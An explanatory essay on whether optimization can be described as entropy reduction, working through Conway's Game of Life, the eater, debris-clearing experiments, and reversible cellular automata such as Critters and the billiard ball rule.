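# Optimization as entropy reduction in irreversible and reversible cellular automata

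## What does it mean to describe optimization as a reduction of entropy?

In the study of agents and goal-directed systems, optimization is a process that brings a system from many possible starting states to a few end states. Entropy measures, in bits, the uncertainty about which state a system is in. Optimization lowers that uncertainty by leaving fewer possible states, and several writers have proposed that optimization is this fall in entropy.

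Whether entropy can fall this way depends on the laws of the world. Cellular automata are artificial worlds with laws simple enough that people can work out the answer exactly. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, different states can turn into the same state, so the entropy of the whole world can drop. This never happens in a reversible cellular automaton, and known physics looks much more like a reversible automaton than like Life.

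### Cellular automata and the rule of Life

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, with a single local rule that updates all the cells at each time step. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann are usually credited with the idea, around 1950. In *Invertible Cellular Automata*, Toffoli and Margolus (1990) divide the rule into a neighbourhood, which lists the nearby cells that can affect a given cell, and a table, which gives the cell's new state for every combination of states in the neighbourhood. Both are the same everywhere on the grid and at every step.

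A configuration is the state of every cell of the grid, or of a named region, at one time. Applying the table to all cells at once turns a configuration of the grid into exactly one next configuration, its successor. Because there are finitely many states and time moves in whole steps, a computer can follow any finite part of an automaton exactly, without the rounding error that occurs in simulations of continuous physics.

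The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life, and Martin Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced it to the public. The cells are the squares of an endless checkerboard, and each is either live or dead. Each has eight neighbours, four along the sides and four at the corners. The whole law of this world is as follows:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
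- A live cell with four or more live neighbours dies, and so does a live cell with one or none.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Any other dead cell stays dead.

All births and deaths happen at the same moment. In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells just above and just below the middle have three live neighbours each, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, and one step later it is a row again. Conway called this pattern a blinker. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. A single live cell, or any pair, vanishes at the first step.

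### Many starting states, few end states

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes an optimizing system as one whose configuration "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations" from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's example is a team of builders in a closed chamber with timber, food, lighting and a blueprint. The timber can start in any of a huge number of arrangements, and the chamber still ends up containing a house that matches the blueprint. If somebody takes down a wall during construction, the builders put it back up.

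Most physical systems don't correct disturbances the way the building site does. If you move one ball a few inches while the balls on a billiard table are still bouncing around, they will probably come to rest in a very different arrangement. Even the building site can't recover if the atoms in the chamber are scrambled so thoroughly that no builders are left to repair anything.

Flint treats an optimizer and the thing it works on as one system. The builders are part of that system, and the system as a whole has the tendency. Flint presents optimizing systems as systems with attractors, an existing term in dynamical systems theory for sets of states that nearby states evolve toward.

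Daniel C, in a post that grew out of work with Aram Ebtekar on algorithmic thermodynamics, points out that an onlooker has little idea where the raw materials are at the start, but can be fairly sure at the end that they form a house. The builders have narrowed the onlooker's probability distribution over where the materials are, which lowers its entropy. *My research agenda in agent foundations* similarly describes something steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states, and lists a satisfactory formal definition among the open questions. In a footnote to *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Alex Altair (2022) gives the short version, that optimization is a decrease in entropy, but warns that the phrase hides "innumerable subtleties". Some of them appear even in simple numerical examples.

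### Counting in bits

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a state drawn from a given probability distribution. If state x has probability p(x), the formula is

H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all the states. Altair explains it through the children's game Guess Who?, in which a player identifies a hidden card by asking yes-or-no questions. With eight equally likely cards, a good question halves the field each time, and three questions always suffice. The entropy is 3 bits.

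Entropy is lower when the probabilities are unequal. If four cards have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, asking about the most likely card first identifies the card in one question half the time. The average number of questions is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75, so the entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely cards. A switch that is on 99 percent of the time has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and a state that is certain has an entropy of zero.

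Life gives an example. Three cells, each ten squares from the next, lie on an otherwise dead grid, and a coin toss for each decides whether it starts out live. The eight possible configurations, written 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111, are equally likely, so the entropy is 3 bits. At the first step every live cell dies of isolation. All eight configurations become the empty grid, and the entropy falls from 3 bits to 0.

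If the three cells are instead side by side in a row, seven of the eight configurations have at most two live cells and lead to the empty grid. The eighth is the full row, a blinker, which alternates between a row and a column. The grid is now empty with probability 7/8 and holds a blinker with probability 1/8. Life has therefore reduced the entropy by nearly 2.5 bits, to about 0.54 bits, where it will remain because the blinker never dies.

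The same arithmetic applies to Flint's picture in general. If a system is equally likely to start in any of N configurations and always ends in one of M targets, its entropy starts at log₂ N and ends no higher than log₂ M, so it falls by at least log₂(N/M) bits. For example, a process that takes 1,024 equally likely starting configurations to 4 targets reduces entropy by at least 8 bits.

It's a crude measure, though. Few people would call Life an optimizer because it cleared three cells from a board. The measure counts how many possibilities have disappeared, so it would be the same whether the remaining outcome were a cathedral or a heap of rubble. It also leaves out the disturbances that Flint cares about. Other definitions include such things, for instance by ranking outcomes according to an agent's preferences.

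Another difficulty is that Shannon entropy describes a probability distribution, not a single configuration. Someone who had watched the coins land would know exactly which cells were live, so for that person the entropy would be 0 both before and after the step, even though the same cells died.

### Macrostates and shared information

One way to assign an entropy to a single configuration is to group configurations into macrostates, which are sets of configurations that share some coarse property, such as the number of live cells in a block. The coarse-grained entropy of a configuration is the logarithm of the number of configurations in its macrostate. Physicists call this quantity Boltzmann entropy, and *Generalized Stat Mech* defines it the same way.

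The 16 configurations of a block of four cells can be grouped into macrostates by how many cells are live. Only one configuration has no live cells, so that macrostate has an entropy of log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Six have exactly two live cells, which gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If the block goes from two live cells to none, its coarse-grained entropy falls by about 2.58 bits. This fall depends on how the configurations are grouped, but not on what anyone knew beforehand. If they were grouped by whether the top left cell is live, each macrostate would contain eight configurations and have an entropy of 3 bits, so the entropy would not change.

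Altair illustrates this with the Rubik's Cube. Twelve arrangements of the cube are one quarter turn away from solved, so the macrostate they form has an entropy of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. An arrangement picked at random from all possible arrangements takes about 65 bits to specify. Order in this sense only means belonging to a small set, and people choose the sets they care about.

When the macrostate itself is uncertain, the coarse-grained entropy is the Shannon entropy of the macrostates plus the average logarithm of their sizes. If a fair coin toss decides whether each of the four cells is live, the number of live cells has an entropy of about 2.03 bits and the average logarithm is about 1.97 bits. They add up to 4 bits, the entropy of four fair coin tosses.

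Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one part of the world reduces the uncertainty about another. For parts A and B it equals H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), where H(A,B) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose cell A is live with probability one half and cell B is an exact copy of it. Each cell has 1 bit of entropy, and so does the pair, since the cells are either both live or both dead. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If a separate coin toss decides each cell, the pair has 2 bits of entropy and the mutual information is 0. If B matches A only three times out of four, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

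The formula matters for optimizers because it implies that the entropies of the parts can add up to more than the entropy of the whole, so the entropy of one part can change while that of the whole stays fixed.

### Reversible rules

A cellular automaton is reversible if every configuration has exactly one predecessor, so that the past can in principle be worked out from the present. Equivalently, the map from each configuration to its successor is one-to-one (no two configurations share a successor) and onto (every configuration has a predecessor). Toffoli and Margolus call this property "invertibility" and identify it with what physicists call microscopic reversibility. They distinguish it from invariance under time reversal, which is a stronger property, since a reversible automaton always has a backward law but that law may look nothing like the forward one.

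By contrast, a step erases information when two different configurations lead to the same result, so that the result alone doesn't show which came before. *Physics-Like Models of Computation* (Margolus, 1984) gives the simplest evidence that Life does this: an area of dead cells may have been dead one step earlier, or may have held a few isolated live cells that then died.

Two toy rules on a pair of cells illustrate the contrast. The erasing rule sets the second cell to 0, whatever its previous value. The permuting rule flips the second cell if the first is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. Neither rule is a proper cellular automaton, because the two cells follow different instructions, but the counting works the same way.

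| Before | After the erasing rule | After the permuting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 00 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 |

Under the erasing rule, 00 has two predecessors and 01 has none, so the rule is neither one-to-one nor onto. If all four configurations start out equally likely, the erasing rule reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1. The permuting rule only shuffles the four configurations, and applying it twice restores the original configuration.

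The permuting rule leaves the entropy at 2 bits, and it also preserves the entropy of any other starting distribution. If the four configurations, in the order of the table, have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. The permuting rule only changes which configuration has which probability, and H doesn't depend on that, so the entropy stays the same. Entropy falls exactly when configurations that could have occurred merge. The erasing rule merges the first two configurations and the last two, which leaves probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 and an entropy of about 0.81 bits.

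### Why the picture is in trouble

Flint's optimizing system has fewer target configurations than starting configurations, so at least two starting configurations must end at the same target. A reversible rule never merges two configurations of the whole world in any number of steps. Daniel C explains that reversible laws send each exact state to a different exact state, so the world as a whole cannot go from many possible states to fewer.

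Margolus compares how irreversible and invertible cellular automata look when they start from randomly filled cells. Under Life, which is irreversible, structures form and dissolve, and small moving patterns cross the empty stretches between them. Under an invertible rule, the grid looks as random at every step as it did at the start. An invertible rule maps configurations one-to-one, and few configurations look simple, so it can take only a few of the many random-looking ones to simple-looking ones.

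Life is irreversible, but physics appears to be reversible, which is a reason to look beyond Life. Margolus (1998), in *Crystalline Computation*, describes reversibility as an important property of all microscopic physical dynamics. Altair makes the same point in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), with the qualification that our universe appears to have a reversible rule "at least to an extremely good approximation".

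Another of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the program recovers, and once it has fully converged, its output is bit for bit what it would have been without the interference. In a reversible world, however, runs with and without the interference can never arrive at the same total state, so they must still differ somewhere, in the computer's memory or in the warm air around it.

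Flint's essay defines an optimizing system as physically closed, but its wording also allows for convergence in only a part, because it describes the configuration of "some part of the universe" moving towards the targets. A part can still converge under a reversible rule, provided that the differences between the starting points remain in the rest of the world.

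## How does the Game of Life destroy information, and what does that make possible?

The Game of Life's rule can erase every difference between two starting grids. For example, a lone live cell dies at the first step, leaving the same empty grid that would have resulted from starting with no live cells.

Removing any one cell from a two-by-two block leaves what Life enthusiasts call a pre-block. Each of its three cells has two live neighbours and survives, while the empty corner has three and comes alive. The four pre-blocks and the block itself therefore all have the block as their successor. If someone picks one of these five configurations at random, the entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and a single step reduces it to zero. On an endless grid, the block has infinitely many other predecessors, because any number of isolated live cells could sit far away from it and die at the same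 step.

Each configuration has only one successor, so if two configurations on a grid of fixed size merge into the same successor, some configuration on that grid must have no predecessor.

### What a single step erases

Suppose a coin toss decides the state of every cell on a large grid whose opposite edges join up. All configurations are equally likely, so the entropy is exactly 1 bit per cell. A cell's next state depends on the three-by-three square around it, and that square has 2⁹ = 512 equally likely arrangements. The arrangements that produce a live centre are easy to count:

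- 28 have a live centre with two live neighbours.
- 56 have a live centre with three live neighbours.
- 56 have a dead centre with three live neighbours.

Of the 512 equally likely states of a cell and its eight neighbors, 140 make the cell live after one step, a probability of about 0.273. *Conway's Game of Life as an Analogue to a Habitable World* (McCrum and Kee, 2024) derives the same figure and notes that experiments also give about 27 percent.

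The entropy of one such cell is

0.273 × log₂(1/0.273) + 0.727 × log₂(1/0.727) ≈ 0.846 bits.

The entropy of a whole grid can't exceed the sum of the entropies of its cells. After one step it is therefore at most 0.846 bits per cell, so the step destroys at least 0.154 bits per cell. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, that is at least 161,000 bits. The true loss is larger, because adjacent cells share six of the nine cells that determine their next states. Their new states are therefore correlated, and the sum of the cell entropies doesn't subtract this mutual information.

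If all configurations start out equally likely, a rule that never merged any would keep them equally likely, so half the cells would still be live after one step. That would require 256 of the 512 possible three-by-three arrangements to produce a live centre, but only 140 do in Life.

### Lost information lowers the entropy

Merging lowers the entropy of the grid, which measures uncertainty about its present state. It also destroys information about the past, so uncertainty about earlier states grows. In online debates about Life, people sometimes mistake this second uncertainty for the grid's entropy and conclude that merging must raise entropy.

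The two quantities are linked. Write H(before) for the entropy of the grid before a step, H(after) for its entropy afterwards, and H(before | after) for the average uncertainty about the earlier configuration that remains for someone who knows the later one exactly. Since the earlier configuration fixes the later one,

H(before) = H(after) + H(before | after).

If a coin toss decides whether the grid starts with one live cell or none, the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1, because the present state is certain but gives no information about which starting state led to it. For the random grid, the 1 bit per cell splits into at most 0.846 bits of uncertainty about the present and at least 0.154 bits about the past. Under a reversible rule the last term is always zero, so the entropy of the whole grid stays constant.

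The equation also implies that H(after) can never exceed H(before), in Life or any other deterministic automaton. Coarse-grained entropy, however, can rise even in Life. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, takes more than a thousand steps to settle and scatters debris over a wide area. A single starting configuration leads to a single configuration at every step, so the Shannon entropy remains zero. But if macrostates record only how many live cells each block of the grid contains, the scattered debris belongs to a far larger macrostate than the original five cells.

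### The eater

Life can also erase a bit with a small device that returns to its original shape afterwards. The bit can take the form of a glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears in its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The device is a stationary pattern of seven live cells called an eater. According to LifeWiki's *Eater 1*, Bill Gosper discovered in 1971 that it can absorb gliders. Here a glider travelling down and to the right reaches an eater, with O for a live cell:

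```
  start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

...O.....  ..O......  ...O.....  .........  .........
.O.O.....  ...OO....  ....O....  ...O.....  .........
..OO.....  ..OOO....  ..O......  .........  .........
.....OO..  ....OOO..  ......O..  .....OO..  .....OO..
.....O.O.  .....O.O.  ....OO.O.  .....O.O.  .....O.O.
.......O.  .......O.  .......O.  .......O.  .......O.
.......OO  .......OO  .......OO  .......OO  .......OO
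```

At the first step, two extra cells come alive where the glider and the eater meet. At the second, overcrowding kills five cells, including one of the eater's. At the third, that cell has exactly three live neighbours and comes back to life, while most of the glider's remaining cells die of isolation. The one stray cell left dies at the fourth step.

Without a glider, the eater would have stayed as it was for four steps, so both histories end in the same configuration of the whole grid. If a coin toss had decided whether to send the glider, the grid's entropy would have fallen by 1 bit. Nothing leaves the collision carrying a record of the toss. A thousand well-spaced coin tosses would lower the grid's entropy by a thousand bits and leave the eater unchanged, which no device in a reversible world can do.

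The eater is also a small example of Flint's optimizing system, since it recovers from a disturbance. It can absorb several other patterns, including blinkers and some larger moving patterns, but it doesn't survive every collision. One participant in the forum thread *Life inside the game of life* points out that when a stream of gliders accidentally builds an eater in its own path, the next glider may destroy the eater.

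### Nothing is conserved

The rule doesn't conserve the number of live cells, since a lone live cell dies and a pre-block gains a cell. When an eater destroys a glider, the count goes from 12 to 14, 10, 8 and finally 7. The number of moving patterns isn't conserved either, because eaters remove gliders and a pattern called the glider gun, which Gosper also found, emits a new one every 30 steps as long as nothing disturbs it.

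Any conserved quantity in Life that works like energy, with each small area contributing to a constant total, is useless for tracking what happens, because it gives many patterns, including gliders and eaters, the same value as empty space. If empty space counts as zero, the contributions of patterns that are far apart add up. A glider and an eater that start far apart can turn into the eater alone, so the glider's contribution must be zero. LifeWiki also describes a collision of two gliders that produces an eater and a two-cell spark that soon dies, so the eater's contribution is zero as well. The same is true of everything else that gliders from far apart can build.

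Conway's Game of Life doesn't conserve the number of live cells. Building a pattern uses up no supply of anything, and removing one leaves no waste that has to be stored. *Phase transitions in a conservative Game of Life* (2021) changes the rule so that the numbers of live and dead cells both stay fixed.

### Entropy over longer runs

The calculation for the first step can't be repeated for later steps, because the cells are no longer independent. McCrum and Kee show that if each new density is fed back into the formula as though the cells were still independent, the density approaches about 37 percent. But in Achim Flammenkamp's experiments, random grids with a wide range of starting densities settle at about 2.87 percent. A cell that is live with probability 0.0287 has an entropy of about 0.188 bits, so a grid that started with 1 bit per cell has lost at least 0.81 bits per cell by the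 time it settles.

McCrum and Kee also compare Life with 100 rules drawn at random from the 262,144 that use the same neighbourhood and depend only on a cell's own state and its number of live neighbours. Starting from half-live grids, most of these rules moved away from maximum disorder. Life ended with unusually low entropy, though some rules went lower. A rule that quickly kills every cell would reach the lowest possible entropy, so low entropy is little evidence that the result is interesting or useful.

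In 1978, Schulman and Seiden measured the entropy of individual grids as they evolved. They divided the grid into regions, counted the live cells in each, and estimated how many configurations would give the same counts. They followed this coarse-grained entropy for 400 steps. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (Astore, Frery and colleagues, 2026) describes this work but credits it to the wrong authors.

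Astore and colleagues measured the permutation entropy of 1,024 by 1,024 grids over 10,000 steps. They read the cells along a winding path that keeps neighbours close together, cut the sequence into blocks of 8, 16 or 32 cells, and treated each block as a binary number. They then recorded the size order of every five or six consecutive numbers. Permutation entropy is the Shannon entropy of these orderings, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A random sequence scores close to 1. Grids that began with half their cells live settled at scores between 0.28 and 0.61, depending mostly on block size, so the score can't be read as the number of bits left on the grid.

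The researchers used permutation entropy and a complexity score together to measure how far these half-live grids were from their final state, and found that the distance halved roughly every 1,100 steps. The earlier studies that Astore and colleagues list ran for between 7 and 400 steps, so they probably covered only the beginning of the process.

Grids that began with 80 percent of their cells live ended with much lower scores, between 0.09 and 0.22. Overcrowding explains much of this. If each cell starts live with probability 0.8, only about 1 percent are live after one step, by the same counting as before. The entropy drops from 0.72 bits per cell to at most 0.08.

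### Does erasure make debris easy to clear?

Life enthusiasts use "ash" for the debris that random grids settle into, mostly blocks, blinkers and other small patterns that stay in place. Whether a machine could clear ash away became a practical question after Flint (2021) asked, in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, whether a small prepared region could determine the fate of a vast random grid. In the comments, Altair wrote that Life's irreversibility allows entropy to decrease everywhere at once, and considered this a good reason to believe that an ash-clearing machine is possible. Another commenter, JenniferRM, expected a limit like the one on Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules but must produce entropy to use information about them. In Life, the limit would be on how much ash a machine could clear with a given amount of advance information about it.

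Altair's point means that the counting argument that limits optimizers in a reversible world doesn't apply to Life, since states can merge. But the rule determines which states merge and what they become. For example, the toy rule that sets the second of two cells to 0 never changes the first cell, so it doesn't help an optimizer make the first cell 0 or the second cell 1.

Ash poses a similar problem. Once every pattern on the grid is either still or repeating, Life stops erasing information, and the ash lasts forever unless something hits it. Two different repeating configurations can't evolve into the same configuration, because they would then stay identical and couldn't each return to their own starting shape.

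Gurkenglas, another commenter on Flint's essay, suggested covering the ash with gliders to stir up the chaos again, letting it settle, and repeating this many times. McCrum and Kee's results give some reason to doubt that this would clear the ash. If random grids with very different starting densities all settle at about 2.87 percent, freshly stirred ash may well settle there too, in which case the process would merge different states but still leave ash behind.

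Debris can be cleared when it is sparse and of a known kind. *Louis Howell's question of block clearing in life (simple solution)* (Callahan, 1994) describes three gliders, one behind another, that destroy the first block they meet along the edge of a diagonal band. If each diagonal touches at most a known number of blocks, that many groups of three are enough to clear it, and gliders can then start on the next diagonal. Callahan writes that "states merge but never bifurcate", so repeated collisions can reduce the possible states until only empty space is left.

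This method needs no advance information about where the blocks are, so a strict version of JenniferRM's limit is false for sparse fields of blocks. Groups of gliders that meet no block keep flying, and counting these groups would show how many blocks the diagonal held. Eaters on the far side could absorb the gliders and erase that information too.

The method depends on the spacing, because the debris from one collision must not reach another block. Howell replied that small objects can't be assumed to lie far apart, even in a very sparse random field. Callahan doubted that a stream of gliders could deal with every possibility in a dense field. In his experiments, streams would bore into debris until a collision set off an explosion. Further gliders fed the explosion, which spread back towards the source and undid most of the progress.

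Later experiments had mixed results. Oscar Cunningham, who also commented on Flint's essay, fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes and found that the collisions made more ash than they removed, and the ash grew back towards the source. In *Life inside the game of life*, the user itaibn reports more success with a single lane. With one glider every 200 steps, it took about 20 gliders on average to lengthen the path by one cell, and some paths reached 10,000 cells. Gliders sent every 100 or 30 steps didn't seem to work. A method for widening the path to two lanes looked promising at first, but itaibn withdrew it after further tests in January 2015. Sometimes an eater or a similar object in the ash blocked the path.

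The growing ash is consistent with the earlier claims about entropy. A fixed sequence of gliders adds no uncertainty, so the number of possible configurations of the whole grid can't have increased. The remaining uncertainty has spread over a larger area, and the coarse-grained entropy can rise as it spreads.

So Altair was right that no general law prevents it, but we can't infer much from irreversibility alone about how hard the job is. The best evidence that it can be done comes from constructions. Dave Greene, a Life pattern builder, wrote under Flint's essay that experiments up to October 2021 had made a workable cleaning mechanism look much more likely, though they had not fully proved it. Greene thought a machine based on it might succeed more than 99 percent of the time but would never be foolproof. One participant in *Life inside the game of life* explains why, using a proposed machine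 that tests each spot with a spark and waits for a glider to come back as a signal that the spot is clear. Somebody could arrange debris that sends back a false signal, and the machine would start building in a space still full of junk.

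## Which cellular automata are reversible, and what do they conserve?

Most cellular automaton rules merge states, as Life does. For a row of two-state cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, there are 256 possible rules. Only six are reversible, according to Wolfram Science, the online edition of Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*. Under each of those six, every cell just copies one cell from the step before, either unchanged or flipped. With three states per cell there are about 7.6 trillion rules, of which 1,800 are reversible.

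It can also be hard to tell whether a rule is reversible. In 1972, Amoroso and Patt found a procedure that always gives the answer for one-dimensional automata. Toffoli and Margolus report that Jarkko Kari later proved that no such procedure exists in two dimensions. A long enough search will find the inverse of any reversible two-dimensional rule, because the inverse is also a cellular automaton and there is a simple test of whether two rules undo each other, but the search never ends if the rule isn't reversible.

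So people who want reversible rules usually construct them. An ordinary rule table maps the states of several cells to the state of one. Life's table has 512 possible inputs and only two possible outputs, so the table itself can't be run backwards. Two constructions avoid this problem.

### Permuting blocks

The first construction, called the Margolus neighbourhood, divides the grid into blocks of two by two cells and replaces each block according to a table. A block of two-state cells has 16 possible configurations, so the table has 16 inputs and 16 outputs. At the next step, the block boundaries move one cell across and one cell down, so each new block contains one cell from each of four old ones. The boundaries alternate between these two positions so that patterns can move from one block to another.

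Such a rule is reversible exactly when its table is a permutation, meaning that no two blocks have the same result. The proof is short:

- If the table is a permutation, each block could have come from only one earlier block. The blocks cover the grid without overlapping, so the whole configuration has exactly one predecessor. The inverse table, applied to the same blocks, recovers it.
- If the table is not a permutation, two different blocks have the same result. Two configurations that differ only in that one block then merge.

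Likewise, if the table conserves the number of live cells in each block, it conserves the number on the whole grid.

A cellular automaton must follow the same rule at every place and time. Toffoli and Margolus meet this requirement, even though the cuts alternate, by treating each block as a single cell with 16 states and two steps as one.

Three block rules come up often in discussions of reversible worlds. Margolus designed the billiard ball automaton in 1983 as a digital version of a computer made of colliding balls. Toffoli and Margolus described Critters a few years later. The Single Rotation rule comes from a blog post, *The Single Rotation rule* (2013), whose author posts as dmishin. The full rules are:

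| Live cells in block | Critters, odd steps | Critters, even steps | Billiard ball | Single Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or four | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| One | no change | moves to opposite corner | moves to opposite corner | moves one corner clockwise |
| Two, side by side | both move straight across | both move straight across | no change | no change |
| Two, on a diagonal | move to other diagonal | move to other diagonal | move to other diagonal | no change |
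| Three | dead cell moves to opposite corner | no change | no change | no change |

Each column is a permutation that maps every block to one of the same kind, with the same number of live cells. All three rules are therefore reversible and conserve the live count.

The two-column form of Critters comes from *Living in Critters' world* (Marotta, 2005). The original form uses one table at every step. It flips all four cells of a block unless exactly two are live, and also rotates a block with three live cells by a half turn. This makes the number of live cells after a step equal to the number of dead cells before it, so the screen flickers. Swapping live and dead cells at every other step removes the flicker and gives Marotta's version.

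In the billiard ball automaton, a lone live cell travels in a straight diagonal line, because each time it reaches the opposite corner of its block, the new cuts place it in its original corner of a new block. In Critters it hops back and forth between two diagonal neighbours, and under Single Rotation it circles around a two-by-two square. In both cases it returns to its starting place every four steps.

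### A glider, forwards and back

Critters has a glider of four live cells, which moves two cells in four steps. Here it travels to the right, with O for a live cell:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4

O...     O...     ...O     ...O     ..O.
.O..     ..O.     .O..     ..O.     ...O
.O..     ..O.     .O..     ..O.     ...O
O...     O...     ...O     ...O     ..O.
```

At odd steps, the four cells in the middle of the picture form one block, and the cells around the edge belong to blocks that extend beyond the picture. At even steps, the blocks are the four quarters of the picture.

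1. The two live cells in the middle block are side by side, so they move across it. The other two are alone in their blocks and stay put.
2. Each quarter now holds one live cell, which moves to the opposite corner.
3. The middle block again holds two live cells side by side, and they move across. The other two stay.
4. The two right-hand quarters each hold a diagonal pair, which moves to the other diagonal. The original shape has reappeared two cells to the right.

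Applying either Critters table twice to the same blocks restores their original state. To go backwards from the last picture, we apply the even table to the quarters again, which switches the diagonal pairs back and gives the picture for step 3. The odd table then moves the middle pair back to the left, the even table returns all four cells to the opposite corners of their quarters, and the odd table moves the middle pair left once more, which restores the starting picture. Marotta describes this as repeating the latest step and then alternating as usual.

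The billiard ball automaton runs backwards in the same way. Single Rotation needs a different table, which turns lone cells anticlockwise.

### Second-order rules

The other construction, due to Edward Fredkin, lets the next state depend on the last two steps. If each cell has k possible states, numbered from 0 to k − 1, the rule is

next state = f(neighbourhood now) − previous state,

with the subtraction done modulo k, so that the numbers wrap around. Rearranging gives

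previous state = f(neighbourhood now) − next state.

Any two consecutive configurations therefore determine both the one before them and the one after. This is true for any function f, even one that would merge states on its own. Subtracting from f is one way to permute the k states. Toffoli and Margolus note that any other permutation also works, as long as the present neighbourhood alone determines which one to apply.

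A single grid no longer determines the future, so the full configuration consists of two consecutive grids. The rule becomes an ordinary cellular automaton if each cell stores both its present and previous states.

Fredkin's method turns Life into a reversible rule by applying Life to the current grid and then subtracting the previous grid. With two states, subtracting means flipping every cell that was live in the previous grid. For example, if the grid is empty at step 0 and holds a pre-block (the three-cell pattern that Life turns into a block) at step 1, it holds a block at step 2, because no cells were live at step 0 and so none are flipped.

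| Step | Life alone would give | Live one step earlier | New grid | Live cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | block | nothing | block | 4 |
| 3 | block | pre-block | missing corner only | 1 |
| 4 | nothing | block | block | 4 |
| 5 | block | missing corner | pre-block | 3 |
| 6 | block | block | nothing | 0 |
| 7 | nothing | pre-block | pre-block | 3 |

In this table, "one step earlier" means one step before the grid that Life acts on. Steps 6 and 7 repeat steps 0 and 1, so the pattern cycles every six steps. The grid is empty at step 6, but the pattern comes back because the cells still store the pre-block from step 5. Ordinary Life would have stayed at the block from step 2 on.

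### What the three block rules conserve and compute

A constant number of live cells rules out anything like Life's glider gun, since an endless stream of gliders would need an endless supply of live cells. Critters also conserves something less obvious. Margolus points out that the number of live cells along every second diagonal of the grid always stays odd or always stays even. If one of these diagonals starts with an odd number, it can never become empty. A glider can cross these diagonals only because it always has an even number of cells on each. In the picture of the glider at the start, its top two cells share one such diagonal and its bottom two share another.

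Glider collisions in Critters do not always conserve momentum. Marotta simulated such collisions and found some that would look normal on a billiard table. In another, two gliders meet at right angles and each goes back the way it came, which reverses their total momentum.

The billiard ball automaton and Single Rotation both have objects that nothing can change. One is a two-by-two square of live cells that a block boundary cuts in half. When the block boundaries shift, a new one halves the square in the other direction. Every block that contains part of the square therefore always has at least two live cells side by side, and both rules leave such a block unchanged whatever else is in it. The same argument works backwards in time, so, as *The Single Rotation rule* explains, no interaction could have made such an object. No machine in either world can achieve a goal that requires changing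 the number of these squares.

In the billiard ball automaton, these squares act as mirrors, which help to build computers. Fredkin's original model sends two balls along crossing paths. If both arrive at once, they bounce and leave on paths shifted outwards. If only one arrives, it goes straight on. A ball on an outer path shows that both inputs were present, and a ball on an inner path shows that only one was. The inputs can be worked out from the outputs, so the collision erases no information. With mirrors to guide the balls, collisions like this can form any logic circuit. In the automaton, a ball is a pair of live cells moving one behind the other. Collisions and mirrors delay the ball slightly, and Margolus worked out how to adjust the timing so that the circuits still work.

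Critters can also run any computation. Margolus showed that a pair of its gliders can act as a ball, and two single live cells as the ends of a mirror.

The blog post gives no such proof for Single Rotation. One reader suggested storing numbers as the distances to two faraway patterns, which moving patterns would push or pull, but did not know whether any patterns respond this way. The rule does have many moving patterns, called spaceships. The smallest are six spaceships of four cells each. The fastest of these takes 12 steps to move two cells, and the slowest takes 368.

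Arthur Burks conjectured that a reversible cellular automaton couldn't be computationally universal, and a published proof seemed to confirm this. In 1976 Toffoli proved the opposite by embedding irreversible automata in reversible ones with an extra dimension. But a universal automaton can't necessarily rearrange any region at will. Luke Schaeffer's later block automaton allows this, but the indestructible squares in the billiard ball automaton prevent it.

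### Does reversibility bring conservation with it?

Altair, who recommends reversible automata for studying optimization, writes that Life, unlike physics, has no obvious conservation laws, that objects in it often disappear, and that most collisions destroy both objects. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* suggests that a reversible rule provides most of the properties that Life lacks.

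Reversible cellular automata don't necessarily conserve the number of live cells. The second-order version of Life is reversible, but its live-cell count in the example goes 3, 4, 1, 4, 3, 0. The combined count for each pair of consecutive grids isn't constant either. Altair acknowledges this point and links to another reversible rule that doesn't conserve live cells.

A reversible rule may conserve something else. Margolus describes a simple model of a magnet on a checkerboard. The white squares update at one step and the black squares at the next, and a cell flips if exactly two of its four neighbours are live. Repeating a step on the same squares undoes it, so the rule is reversible. Margolus started a 512 by 512 grid with 10 percent of its cells live. After 100,000 steps, regions of mostly live cells covered about half of it. The total length of the boundaries between live and dead cells,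 which represents energy in this model, stayed fixed.

Few reversible block rules also conserve the number of live cells. Each of the 16! permutations of the 16 blocks, about 21 trillion in all, gives a reversible rule. To conserve the live count at every step, a permutation must shuffle the four blocks with one live cell among themselves, and do the same with the six that have two and the four that have three. That leaves 4! × 6! × 4! = 414,720 permutations, or about one in 50 million. Among all block tables, reversible or not, about one in 6 billion conserves the live count. Conservation is thus about 120 times as common among reversible rules, but still so rare that a designer who wants it has to build it in.

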